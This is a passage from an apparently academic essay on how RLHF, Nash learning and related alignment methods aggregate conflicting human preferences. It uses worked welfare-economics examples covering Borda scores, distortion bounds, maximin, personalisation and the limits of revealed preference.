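The central step uses options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. The option that is best for Ana has a weighted total equal to her weight, and the one that is best for Chloe has a total equal to Chloe's weight. Anonymity and the relaxed conditions together make the group indifferent between the two options, so the weights must be equal. The usual objection to range normalisation applies here, because this step treats the two options as equally good no matter how much Ana gains from hers or Chloe from hers.

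Equal weights can change which policy is chosen. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, or everybody $30 if the law requires a single price. The single price raises consumers' total monetary gain from $71,250 to $82,500. On the 0–1 scale, however, the average student's utility falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the average adult's rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the normalised sum is higher under separate prices.

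### What the rivals give up

Anyone who rejects weighted sums has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises, and the coin toss between A and C shows the options. Maximin applied to final outcomes violates the Pareto principle, because it ranks E, with its three ratings of 40, above the toss even though everybody prefers the toss. Maximin applied to expected ratings gives the toss 50 and E 40, so it ranks the toss above E, as everybody does. But it also ranks the toss above both A and C, which no expected-utility ranking can do.

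Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 for giving up the Pareto principle here. However the coin lands, somebody ends up with 0, and an egalitarian who could see the result in advance would choose E either way. They conclude that he should choose E now. But here, unlike in the bet on the weather, nobody has made a mistake about the odds. Ana, Ben and Chloe understand the risk and want to take it, which makes overruling them harder to justify.

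The rivals also need different information about people, and each has a case that it handles badly.

| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains and losses | One person with enormous gains outweighs everyone else |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels | A tiny gain for the worst off outweighs any loss to people who stay better off |
| Product of gains over a fallback | Nothing, but each person needs a known fallback | One person left at the fallback cancels everyone's gains |
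| Sum of square roots of welfare | Levels and gains, with a meaningful zero | It can forbid a gamble that affects only the person who wants it |

The best argument for maximin is that the worst-off people have the strongest claim to be helped, and that small benefits to others shouldn't outweigh that claim, however many there are. The sum lets them outweigh it if there are enough. Leximin deals with ties, but it still gives the worst off absolute priority, so it faces the same hard case as maximin. Maximin is also sensitive to estimation errors. With thousands of users, the person with the lowest estimated utility may be the one whose utility the system has underestimated most. This is a concern for methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which apply maximin to learned rewards.

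The product is attractive when people can't agree on a common scale, but a change in one person's fallback can change the winner. Suppose Ana rates policy F at 70, Ben rates it at 45 and Chloe rates it at 90. If everybody's fallback is 0, the product is 287,375 for B and 283,500 for F, so B wins. If Ana can leave for a rival assistant that she rates at 50, the products become 26,125 and 81,000, and F wins. Ben then loses 10 points and Chloe loses 5 because Ana has an alternative. This is realistic as a description of bargaining, but it is a poor principle of welfare. Peitler and Schlag add that no group ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms would produce Nash's solution.

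A sum of square roots avoids the extremes of maximin and still favours the badly off, but it requires a zero point that isn't arbitrary. Suppose one option gives two people 4 units of welfare each and another gives them 0 and 9. The square roots add up to 4 for the first option and 3 for the second, so the equal option wins. If we move the zero so that every number rises by 16, the sums become about 8.94 and 9, and the unequal option wins. Learned rewards have no natural zero, so a designer who uses this rule has to decide what level of welfare counts as zero.

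The square root is hardest to defend when only one person is affected. Suppose Chloe's utility does measure her welfare, and she prefers an even chance of 100 or 0 to a certain 45. The square roots average 5 for the gamble and 6.7 for the certainty, so the rule selects the certain 45 against her preference. Prioritarians can reply that a benefit to Chloe matters more in outcomes where she is worse off. But it is odd to call this concern for Chloe when the gamble gives her higher expected welfare.

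### Systems with an explicit welfare function

*Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early language-model experiment, led by the AI laboratory DeepMind, that made the combining rule explicit. Participants wrote short opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter model then drafted statements that the members of a small group might all accept, and the participants rated their agreement with each draft.

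The team trained a reward model on these ratings to predict how much a particular person would agree with a particular statement. To produce a final statement, the system generated several drafts, predicted each member's agreement with each draft, and combined the predictions with a social welfare function. The functions ranged from the average to rules that favour the least satisfied member. A designer could change the ethics of the system by choosing a different function, without collecting new data.

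Participants preferred the resulting statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of a language model that had only received instructions, and more than 65 per cent of the time over the best opinion written by a human participant. A version without the final ranking step did significantly worse, so choosing among drafts with the welfare function helped. In another test, the team secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, which is good evidence that the system used what people had written and didn't just produce bland text.

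The system combined numbers that measured agreement with a statement. A person can agree with a statement about taxes even if the government would make her poorer by acting on it. The average also treats one step on Ana's agreement scale as equal to one step on Chloe's. This is less troubling here because members of a discussion can reasonably claim an equal say whatever they feel.

A successor called the Habermas Machine, described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), dropped that assumption. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts and combined the rankings with a voting method. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time. Voting removes the need to compare intensities, but a member who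 finds a draft intolerable then counts no more than one who finds it slightly clumsy.

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that the whole field should treat welfare as a basic concern, alongside others such as generalisation to new data. They point out that a standard objective already contains a welfare function. Training a classifier for accuracy amounts to giving each person a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, and averaging the results. In their example, a school uses predictions to choose which students get help with a final exam. Maximising accuracy ignores how much each student would gain from passing and whether those selected will take part.

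Their general objective is the average of w(x) · u(x, y; π), where u is the utility of a person with features x and label y under policy π, and w is a weight that a social planner chooses. Writing the objective this way makes its assumptions explicit and helps show the incentives it creates. For example, if students who say they need help more receive more weight, they have a reason to exaggerate.

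Rosenfeld and Xu also discuss critics. Some expect better prediction to solve these problems without economics, while others would develop machine learning and social policy separately and combine them later. Rosenfeld and Xu answer that better models won't eliminate scarcity, and that work on fairness has already shown the need to build social aims into training. They also list older objections to welfare economics, including subjectivity, cardinal utility and comparisons between people, but they mostly present the alternatives as complementary and don't answer the objections one by one. Their planner has to supply the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, and must still choose a normalisation even if every weight is set to 1.

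Some of their alternative formulas also need care. One, which they call leximin, ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the utility of the person in place i by αⁱ, with α between 0 and 1. If α is ½, a gain of three points for the second-worst-off person outweighs a loss of one point for the worst off, which cannot happen under true leximin. This compromise may be an improvement, but it requires people's gains to be comparable as well as their levels.

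Another formula takes the average of people's utilities and subtracts an inequality penalty of λ times their variance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a utility of 50, and a change raises Chloe's to 100 without affecting the others. The average rises from 50 to about 67, but the variance rises from 0 to about 556. With λ at 0.05, the score falls from 50 to about 39. A system trained on this formula would prevent Chloe's gain even though it makes nobody worse off, which violates the Pareto principle even when no risk is involved.

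## What a reward model maximises when annotators disagree

Standard RLHF fits a single reward to pooled comparisons, and that reward acts as a social welfare function even though nobody chose it as one. When annotators disagree, it can rank the options differently from the sum of the annotators' utilities.

### One reward for Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose we divide the ratings in the table by 100, so that utilities run from 0 to 1, and give all three people a choice precision β of 5. Each of them compares every pair of policies equally often. The Bradley–Terry model then implies these choice frequencies, in per cent:

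| Comparison | Ana and Ben, each | Chloe | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90.5 | 0.9 | 60.6 |
| A over C | 99.3 | 0.7 | 66.4 |
| B over C | 94.0 | 43.8 | 77.3 |

A developer who pools the data uses only the last column. With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting reward is about 1.01 for A and 0.86 for B. A system trained to raise this reward will favour A, even though B has the higher total utility (2.05 against 2.00). Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because these are already the frequencies that unlimited data would give.

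The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens. Ana's gap of 0.45 between A and B moves her choices 40.5 percentage points away from an even split. Chloe's gap of 0.95 is more than twice as large, but it moves hers only 49.1 points. However much worse A became for her, her choices could never move more than 50 points. If β were 1, everyone's choices would be more random, the curve would be nearly straight over the range of these gaps, and the pooled reward would rank B first. At β = 2 it already ranks A first, so more reliable annotators can make the pooled objective worse.

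*The Sign Estimator* derives a general version of this result for utilities that are linear in an output's features, when the feature differences between compared outputs are normally distributed. The pooled fit is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of her choices. Hesitant annotators therefore get more weight than decisive ones, because choices split 50–50 have a variance of 0.25 and choices split 99–1 have a variance of about 0.01.

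Under the paper's assumptions, a person's weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of her utilities, so her total influence levels off instead of disappearing. The paper therefore overstates the result when it concludes that, in the limit, the people who care most are ignored. Its two-option example shows this. Suppose 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an option and 30 per cent lose 10. With β at 1, the option wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and gets a positive score, although it lowers average utility by 2.3. If the minority lost a million instead of 10, the score would hardly change, because their opposition would still count only as 30 per cent of the votes.

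### The link to Borda scores

At the best fit, the number of wins that the reward predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. For A, with one comparison against each rival, this means

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.606 + 0.664 = 1.270.

The corresponding sums are 1.167 for B and 0.563 for C. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the options by their actual wins. Dividing each sum by two gives the option's Borda score, the share of its comparisons that it wins: 63.5 per cent for A, 58.3 for B and 28.2 for C. Gölz and colleagues credit this link between reward models and the Borda voting rule to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who pointed it out in 2023.

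An option's Borda score depends on which options it is compared with, and how often. Suppose the developer compares A with C and B with C twice as often as A with B. B does better than A against C, because Ana and Ben both dislike C and Chloe barely prefers it to B. The extra comparisons are just enough to put B first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The developer's choice of which outputs to compare therefore affects which one wins.

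The same problem affects public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes from users with different tasks and tastes, and it collects extra comparisons for new and highly ranked models. Gölz and colleagues show that this kind of ranking can be very sensitive to how often each pair of models is compared. A lead on the site is therefore weaker evidence of higher average utility than it seems, though their result doesn't show that the site's rankings are badly wrong.

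### When the reward overrules everybody

Two axioms from social choice theory apply naturally to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to rank every pair as the majority does, provided that the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, fitting them with the Bradley–Terry penalty, or any of a broad class of similar penalties, can violate both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the original proof contains an incorrect value, but that the result still holds once the value is corrected.

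It may seem strange that a fit to people's choices could contradict a preference they all share. Suppose replies have two features, formality and accuracy. Each point of formality is worth 1 to Ana and Ben and −1 to Chloe, and each point of accuracy is worth 0.5 to all three. With β at 1, annotators mostly make two kinds of comparison:

- One reply is a point more formal and equally accurate. It wins 57.7 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.31.
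- One reply is ten points more formal and a point more accurate. Ana and Ben almost always pick it and Chloe almost never does, so it wins two thirds of the time, a log-odds of 0.69.

A linear reward can match both frequencies exactly. From the first comparison, a point of formality must be worth 0.31. Ten points are then worth 3.1, but the reward difference in the second comparison must be 0.69, so a point of accuracy must be worth about −2.4. The reward penalises accuracy, which everybody wants, because it can't otherwise fit the fact that Chloe is outvoted no more heavily when the formality gap grows. Enough comparisons between replies that differed only in accuracy would correct this.

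Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found the same two failures for more flexible rewards, specifically polynomials of bounded degree. If comparisons cover all directions of feature space evenly, Pareto optimality holds, but majority consistency can still fail.

For a welfare objective, only the first of these failures is clearly a fault. Anyone who wants to raise people's utilities should object to a reward that contradicts everyone's utilities. Majority consistency would require the reward to rank A above B in the table, even though B has the higher total.

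To reduce violations, Nasipuri and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry fit with a linear programme. Each output's reward can deviate from the linear formula by an amount called slack, but the adjusted rewards must respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The programme minimises the total slack plus a penalty for comparisons that the linear formula gets wrong. Developers then discard the slack and keep the linear formula, which they can apply to new outputs.

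They tested this on rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. Using 500 questions at a time, the linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.5 per cent of the unanimous and majority preferences, and the new method reversed 1.4 per cent. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2 and 0.4 per cent. The improvement is large, but the new method directly targets the measure used in the comparison, and the reversals are counted on the same rankings used for fitting. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well either reward would match the preferences of new people about new statements.

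### When the majority tracks the average

Following the majority does lead to the highest average utility if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. Symmetry means that for everyone who gains more than average from a switch between two options, somebody gains less than average by the same amount. The option with the higher average utility then also wins more than half of the comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* follows the majority by replacing the logistic penalty with a count of the comparisons that the reward gets wrong. The best reward then ranks x above y whenever x wins more than half of their comparisons, if a single ranking can do so for every pair.

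*The Sign Estimator* reports a test on simulated personas based on real people, whose utilities didn't have to be symmetric. The method's results differed from the population's average preferences in 8 per cent of comparisons, against 12 per cent for the standard fit. The method doesn't require a record of who made which choice, so developers could add it to existing training with little effort.

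It would still choose A for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Switching from B to A means that Ana and Ben each gain 0.45 and Chloe loses 0.95. The average change is −0.02, and the changes are not symmetric around it, because Chloe's is about twice as far from the average as the other two. Economists often assume that tastes follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric. This may be reasonable for tastes in style, but it is least plausible when a few people have an unusually large stake, such as users who depend on an assistant to work in their language. A majority is also most likely to choose badly in those cases.

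### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss aggregation can cause by adapting distortion from voting theory. They take the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve and divide it by the average utility of the policy a method produces from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. In the table, choosing A gives a ratio of 205/200, or 1.025, so the loss is small.

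Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. With more comparisons per person, the bound still applies to every method that gives little probability to an option that loses to all others.

The proof uses a population whose pooled comparisons contain no information. For β = 5, suppose about 2.5 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for one special reply and 0 for all others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special reply and 0.01 for each of the others. The minority nearly always picks the special reply, and the majority rejects it slightly more often than not. At these group sizes the two effects cancel, so every comparison is split evenly. The special reply has an average utility of 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but nobody could tell from the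 pooled data which reply is special. If there are many replies, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

What is missing is a record of each person's choices over many comparisons, which would let us estimate her utilities separately.

### Why Nash learning attains the bound

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. Each policy produces an output, and its payoff is how much more often people would pick its output than its opponent's. The method looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no permitted opponent can beat on average. If one option wins a majority against every other, as A does, and the system may choose any policy, the equilibrium is to choose that option every time. If majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium is a lottery over several options.

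Its guarantee follows from two facts. First, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the unknown one with the highest average utility. Second, while the logistic curve is not a straight line, we can bound it with straight lines. If W(π) is the average utility of policy π, the share of comparisons that π wins against π* exceeds one half by at most

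β · (W(π)/4 − ℓ · W(π*)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Let π be the Nash policy and π* the best permitted one. The excess can't be negative, so this upper bound on it can't be either, and W(π*) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times W(π). At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099 and the factor is about 2.5, and no method can guarantee a smaller one.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that Nash learning is better for every population. Nash learning chooses A for Ana, Ben and Chloe, as the pooled reward does. Both methods would still choose A if Chloe's utility for it were far lower than anyone could infer from her choices.

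### Why RLHF can do far worse

If the system may choose any output, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or about 6.4 at β = 5. In practice, however, training keeps the system close to its reference model, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Their proof relies on a mismatch between the outputs that annotators compare and the outputs that the system can produce. Here is a version for β = 5, with three replies:

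| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 per cent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The reference model produces x and y equally often and almost never produces z, so training can in effect only shift probability between x and y. In direct comparisons, x beats y 71 per cent of the time. Against z, however, x wins 3.2 per cent of the time and y wins 3.6 per cent, because a few people value y highly. If comparisons with z are 200 times as common as comparisons between x and y, the reward model fits the results of the comparisons with z and gives y the higher score. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to y, which has less than a sixth of x's average utility. If β is 10, x is worth 0.1 to the majority, and the minority is 0.02 per cent of people, then x can have 500 times y's average utility and still get the lower score,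 provided that comparisons with z outnumber those between x and y by an even larger ratio.

Nash learning avoids this problem because its opponents face the same restriction. None of them can use z much, so the result depends on how x does against y, and the method chooses x.

The numbers in this construction are extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare outputs drawn from the reference model. But a milder mismatch between the compared outputs and the reference model is plausible, because developers can reuse comparisons of outputs from other models. If the outputs in each pair are also chosen together rather than independently, the distortion of RLHF can have no upper limit even for a fixed β.

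### The comparisons between people that distortion assumes

These results depend on two assumptions for comparing people's utilities, that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. Here, as elsewhere, a shared β makes a person's consistency the measure of how much she cares. If Chloe cared twice as much but had half the β, every method would still produce the same policy, but that policy could be much further from the best one.

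Distortion also requires a meaningful zero, although adding up utilities does not. If we add 1 to everybody's utility for every reply in the population where all comparisons come out even, no choice changes, and neither does the ranking of replies by average utility. But the averages become 1.025 and 1.01, so the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.01. A distortion of 2.5 therefore means that people lose 60 per cent of their possible welfare only if a utility of 0 is the point at which a reply does them no good. The bounds are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much any group will lose.

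### Answering as a random annotator would

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled RLHF differently, by comparing it to a lottery that draws one annotator at random for each query and does what she would have chosen. The paper considers a system that chooses between two options in response to each query, with the probabilities that its fitted reward implies. If utilities are linear in the features and the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, everyone gets the same expected utility from this system as from the lottery.

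The example shows how this can be true even though one reward can't match all the pooled frequencies. Under the fitted scores, A beats B 53.7 per cent of the time, A beats C 73.3 per cent and B beats C 70.4 per cent, each 6.9 points away from the true frequency. Compared with the lottery, Ana gets A over B less often, and loses 0.45 each time, and B over C less often, and loses 0.55. She also gets A over C more often, and gains 1 each time. The three changes are equally frequent, so her losses and gain cancel. Chloe's gains of 0.95 and 0.05 also cancel her loss of 1.

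Applying a mythical user's reward is equivalent to answering like a random annotator only when the system uses the fitted probabilities as they are. In the training formula with reward r and penalty strength λ, this corresponds to λ = 1 and a reference model that gives both options equal probability. Answering like a random annotator sounds fairer because everybody gets her way some of the time, but a smaller λ shifts the choices towards A, the Borda winner. At λ = 0.1, the same scores make the system favour A over B by more than 4 to 1, and as λ falls further it chooses A almost every time.

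As annotators' choices become more reliable, the lottery approaches what social choice theorists call a random dictatorship, provided that each annotator's share of the comparisons is the same for every query. One person, drawn at random, decides each case as she likes. This has the advantage that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. Its disadvantage is that a mild preference counts as much as an intense one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total utility has no upper limit in the worst case, and estimate it for four sets of human choices:

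| Choices about | Loss compared with the best total (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7 |
| Replies from language models | 26.0 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8 |

The losses are larger where people are more evenly divided.

When choices are noisy, annotators can gain by appearing more decisive than they are. Chloe has an even simpler strategy if the system always picks the option with the highest pooled score. She slightly prefers C to B, but if she always chose B over C, B's Borda score would rise from 58 to 68 per cent and B would overtake A, raising her utility from 0 to 0.95. In this case, the lie also happens to raise total utility.

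### Floors that limit harm

Developers who know which annotator made each choice can estimate each annotator's utilities separately and then choose how to combine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. They set zero at the welfare a person would get from a system that picks between two options at random, so a minimum of zero means that nobody is worse off than with random choices.

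A floor works like an increase in the weight of the people it protects. Suppose a designer gives Chloe's points half the weight of Ana's and Ben's, so that policy A has a weighted total of 200 and policy B has 157.5. Picking one of the three policies at random would give Chloe an expected 65 on her own scale, while A gives her 0. If the floor guarantees her 65, the lottery with the highest weighted total chooses B with a probability of about 68 per cent and A otherwise. Its weighted total is 171, about 15 per cent below A's. Without a floor, the designer could justify the same lottery by raising Chloe's weight from 0.5 to about 0.95, at which A and B tie.

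Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on a dataset of comparisons between language-model replies, collected in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had answered at least 20 questions. Pooled RLHF, a random dictatorship, and even the policy with the highest total welfare each left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. The floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. A small number of people whose floors affected the outcome accounted for the loss. Deciding whether to accept that loss raises the old dispute between maximising total welfare and favouring the worst off, which the designer can now settle openly by choosing a floor.

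The totals still depend on how the annotators' utilities are scaled. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, use the resulting feature weights as that person's utilities, and multiply everyone's utilities by the same β. They don't describe any step for adjusting one person's scale to another's, so more consistent annotators count for more, whatever the reason for their consistency. The fit also includes a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, more strongly when a person has given fewer answers. If two people have identical preferences, the one who answered 20 questions will tend to count for less than the one who answered 200.

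A floor of 0 avoids this problem, because multiplying all of Chloe's utilities by ten doesn't change the cases in which she is better off than with random choices. The same is true of another floor they consider, under which nobody may lose more than 5 per cent of the most she could have gained. Such floors protect people without requiring anyone to know how Chloe's points compare with Ana's, but the designer still needs to know this to maximise the total above the floors.

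### One compromise or several answers

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, does more to protect minorities. It estimates a separate reward for each group of annotators with similar preferences and trains one system to raise the reward of whichever group does worst. If Ana and Ben form one group and Chloe another, the best policy chooses B about 71 per cent of the time and A otherwise, which gives everyone an expected utility of 0.68, whereas maximising the pooled reward would have given Chloe 0.

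This calculation does not use group size, so the policy would be the same if a million people shared Ana's preferences. The policy does depend on each group's zero point, which is arbitrary in learned rewards. For example, adding 0.2 to all of Chloe's utilities would raise the probability of A from 29 to 43 per cent.

Personalisation avoids the compromise by giving different people different outputs. If the assistant can follow policy A for Ana and Ben and policy C for Chloe, each gets a utility of 1. The total is 3, compared with 2.05 for the best shared policy, and nobody has to decide how to weigh Chloe's utility against Ana's and Ben's.

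A system rarely knows each user this well, but it may know which groups she belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. Training one system per group doesn't determine what to give a user who belongs to several, such as a Spanish-speaking lawyer. With ten groups, training one for every combination could require over a thousand systems, each with little data. The paper's method, groupwise learning from human feedback, instead trains a single policy that takes a user's memberships into account. It aims to ensure that within each group, no fixed choice of outputs would beat the policy's outputs on average when the two are compared.

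With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, so at β = 5 no group's distortion exceeds about 2.5. This assumes the same β for everyone. If knowing a person's group tells us nothing about their preferences, no method can guarantee lower distortion. If the members of a group share a favourite output that the system is free to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the group loses almost nothing.

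Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings held back from training. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This means the group got roughly 93 per cent of the average rating it could have had from the best fixed choice, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is a favourable case because people's tastes differ and each person can have a different coffee.

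Personalisation removes the conflict when the system can predict what a user prefers, is allowed to give her that output, and affects nobody else by doing so. These conditions usually hold when a user prefers short answers. Personalisation can't resolve a conflict over a donated heart, however well the system predicts each patient's preference, because only one patient can receive it. It also can't resolve the conflict between Ana, Ben and Chloe if their assistant has to follow one policy for all three, because any choice between A and B then leaves at least one of them worse off than they could have been.

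## When choices do not reveal what is good for the chooser

Personalisation gives each user what a system predicts she will choose, which helps her only if she chooses what is good for her. Welfare economists have long made the same assumption under the name of revealed preference. If Chloe picks x when she could have had y, they infer that x is at least as good for her as y. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 as a theory of what people buy, and using it to judge their welfare requires several further assumptions.

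### What the inference assumes

An analyst who infers Chloe's welfare from her choices must assume that her ranking of the options is complete and transitive, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also require. He must also assume that the ranking stays the same over time, that she knows what she is choosing between, and that she picks what is best for herself. Researchers have found violations of each assumption.

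In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and each of a range of sums of money. Others were given the mug and said at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Everyone could go home with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which figure is the mistake. Many people may have no preference between a mug and $5 until they are asked. Annotators could likewise judge two replies differently depending on whether they are asked which to keep or which to reject.

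The evidence against transitivity is weaker. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which the prize fell from $5 to $4 in small steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Some people preferred the larger prize when comparing adjacent gambles, because the chances looked alike, but preferred the better chance when comparing the first and last. He had selected people with this tendency, and later researchers attribute many apparent cycles to random variation. Still, an annotator could similarly prefer each reply in a series to the one before because it is more polished, though slightly less accurate, and then prefer the first reply to the last when she compares them directly.

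Preferences also change with the time of day. Read and van Leeuwen reported in 1998 that workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, than if they chose after lunch. This was true even when the delivery time was the same. People also overlook information. Some energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, and customers often miss the cheapest option when the tariffs are complicated. An annotator who overlooks a wrong dose in a medical answer makes the same kind of error.

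The assumption that people choose what is best for themselves matters most for systems that learn from clicks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. In their experiment, people who could limit their own future screen time cut it substantially. Economists usually explain such behaviour by present bias, which means multiplying everything after today by an extra factor b below 1. (They normally write this factor as β, but here β stands for choice precision.) Suppose an evening of scrolling gives Chloe 10 units of enjoyment, and tiredness the next day takes away 12. With b at 0.7, she scrolls, because 10 − 0.7 × 12 is 1.6. If she had decided the day before, she would have multiplied both numbers by 0.7, for a total of −1.4, and chosen to go to bed.

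### Counting only uncontradicted choices

Economists have tried to repair the inference from choice to welfare in two main ways. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still infer welfare from choices, but only from those that don't conflict. They distinguish the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation, such as the order of a list, that can affect what someone picks but that an outside judge should ignore. They count x as better than y for a person, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is also available, under any ancillary condition.

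Suppose Chloe is so close to indifferent between B and C that she takes whichever comes first on the list:

| Policies on offer | Her choice, alphabetical list | Her choice, reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B |
| A and C | C | C |
| B and C | B | C |
| A, B and C | B | C |

The chooser never picks A when B or C is available, so P* ranks both above A. But she sometimes picks B over C and sometimes C over B, so P* doesn't rank those two and is incomplete, even though she makes a definite choice every time.

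Gaps can also appear when conditions stay the same. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from all three. Then a P* b and b P* c, but P* does not rank a and c, because she chose each when the other was available.

P* can never contain a cycle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, she could choose nothing from the set of all three, because the presence of another option would rule each one out. Since she has to choose something, there is always at least one option that no other beats. That makes P* usable however erratic her choices are, but a designer who wants to add up ratings needs more than an unbeaten option. If different ways of describing B move Chloe's rating of it between 85 and 95, B's total lies between 195 and 205, so it could be above or below A's total of 200.

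Present bias can leave even larger gaps in the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel treat every way of staging a decision over time as a different condition. They show that P* then ranks a delayed benefit above an immediate one only if the delayed benefit is still larger after being multiplied by the present-bias factor b once for each period of delay. If b is 0.95 per day and there is no other discounting, a benefit 30 days away must be almost five times as large as one today. Someone making a single decision would choose the later benefit if it were about 5 per cent larger. The threshold for P* is so much higher because some sequence of daily decisions could lead her to give up the later benefit.

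An analyst can narrow the gaps by discarding suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood her options, for example because she had to read about them in a dark room. They call a choice a mistake if she made it in a suspect situation and her choices in other situations contradict it. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road. By the same rule, a developer could discard comparisons from annotators who hadn't noticed the wrong dose.

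This doesn't settle what to do about Chloe's scrolling, because she fully understands her options at both times. Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle it either. If we ask in advance, her answer is another advance judgement, and the dispute is about whether to trust those over judgements made in the moment. Bernheim still prefers to define welfare by choice, because he sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly. A hedonist would say the difficulties are worth facing, since how Chloe feels over the two days decides whether she should have gone to bed.

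### Reconstructing an error-free chooser

Preference purification is an attempt to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and to measure her welfare by those choices. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on it when they recommend "nudges", such as placing healthy food at the front of a cafeteria counter, to make people better off by their own standards.

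Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a numerical correction in 2001, for cases such as a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient from her earlier answers about gambles. People tend to give large probabilities too little weight. On a widely used estimate by Tversky and Kahneman, a 95 per cent chance counts as about 79 per cent and a 55 per cent chance as about 45. If Ana, Ben and Chloe answered the lottery questions with that distortion, the corrected ratings of B are 45, 45 and 79. B's total falls from 205 to 169, and A wins. The correction is far larger than B's original lead, so a designer who applies it needs to be confident that people have true ratings that their answers distort.

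Infante and colleagues doubt that removing a person's reasoning errors would reveal a consistent set of preferences. They argue that this approach, called preference purification, pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be complete and consistent. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in the cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is more prominent, so removing all of Joe's errors would not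 remove the effect of the display.

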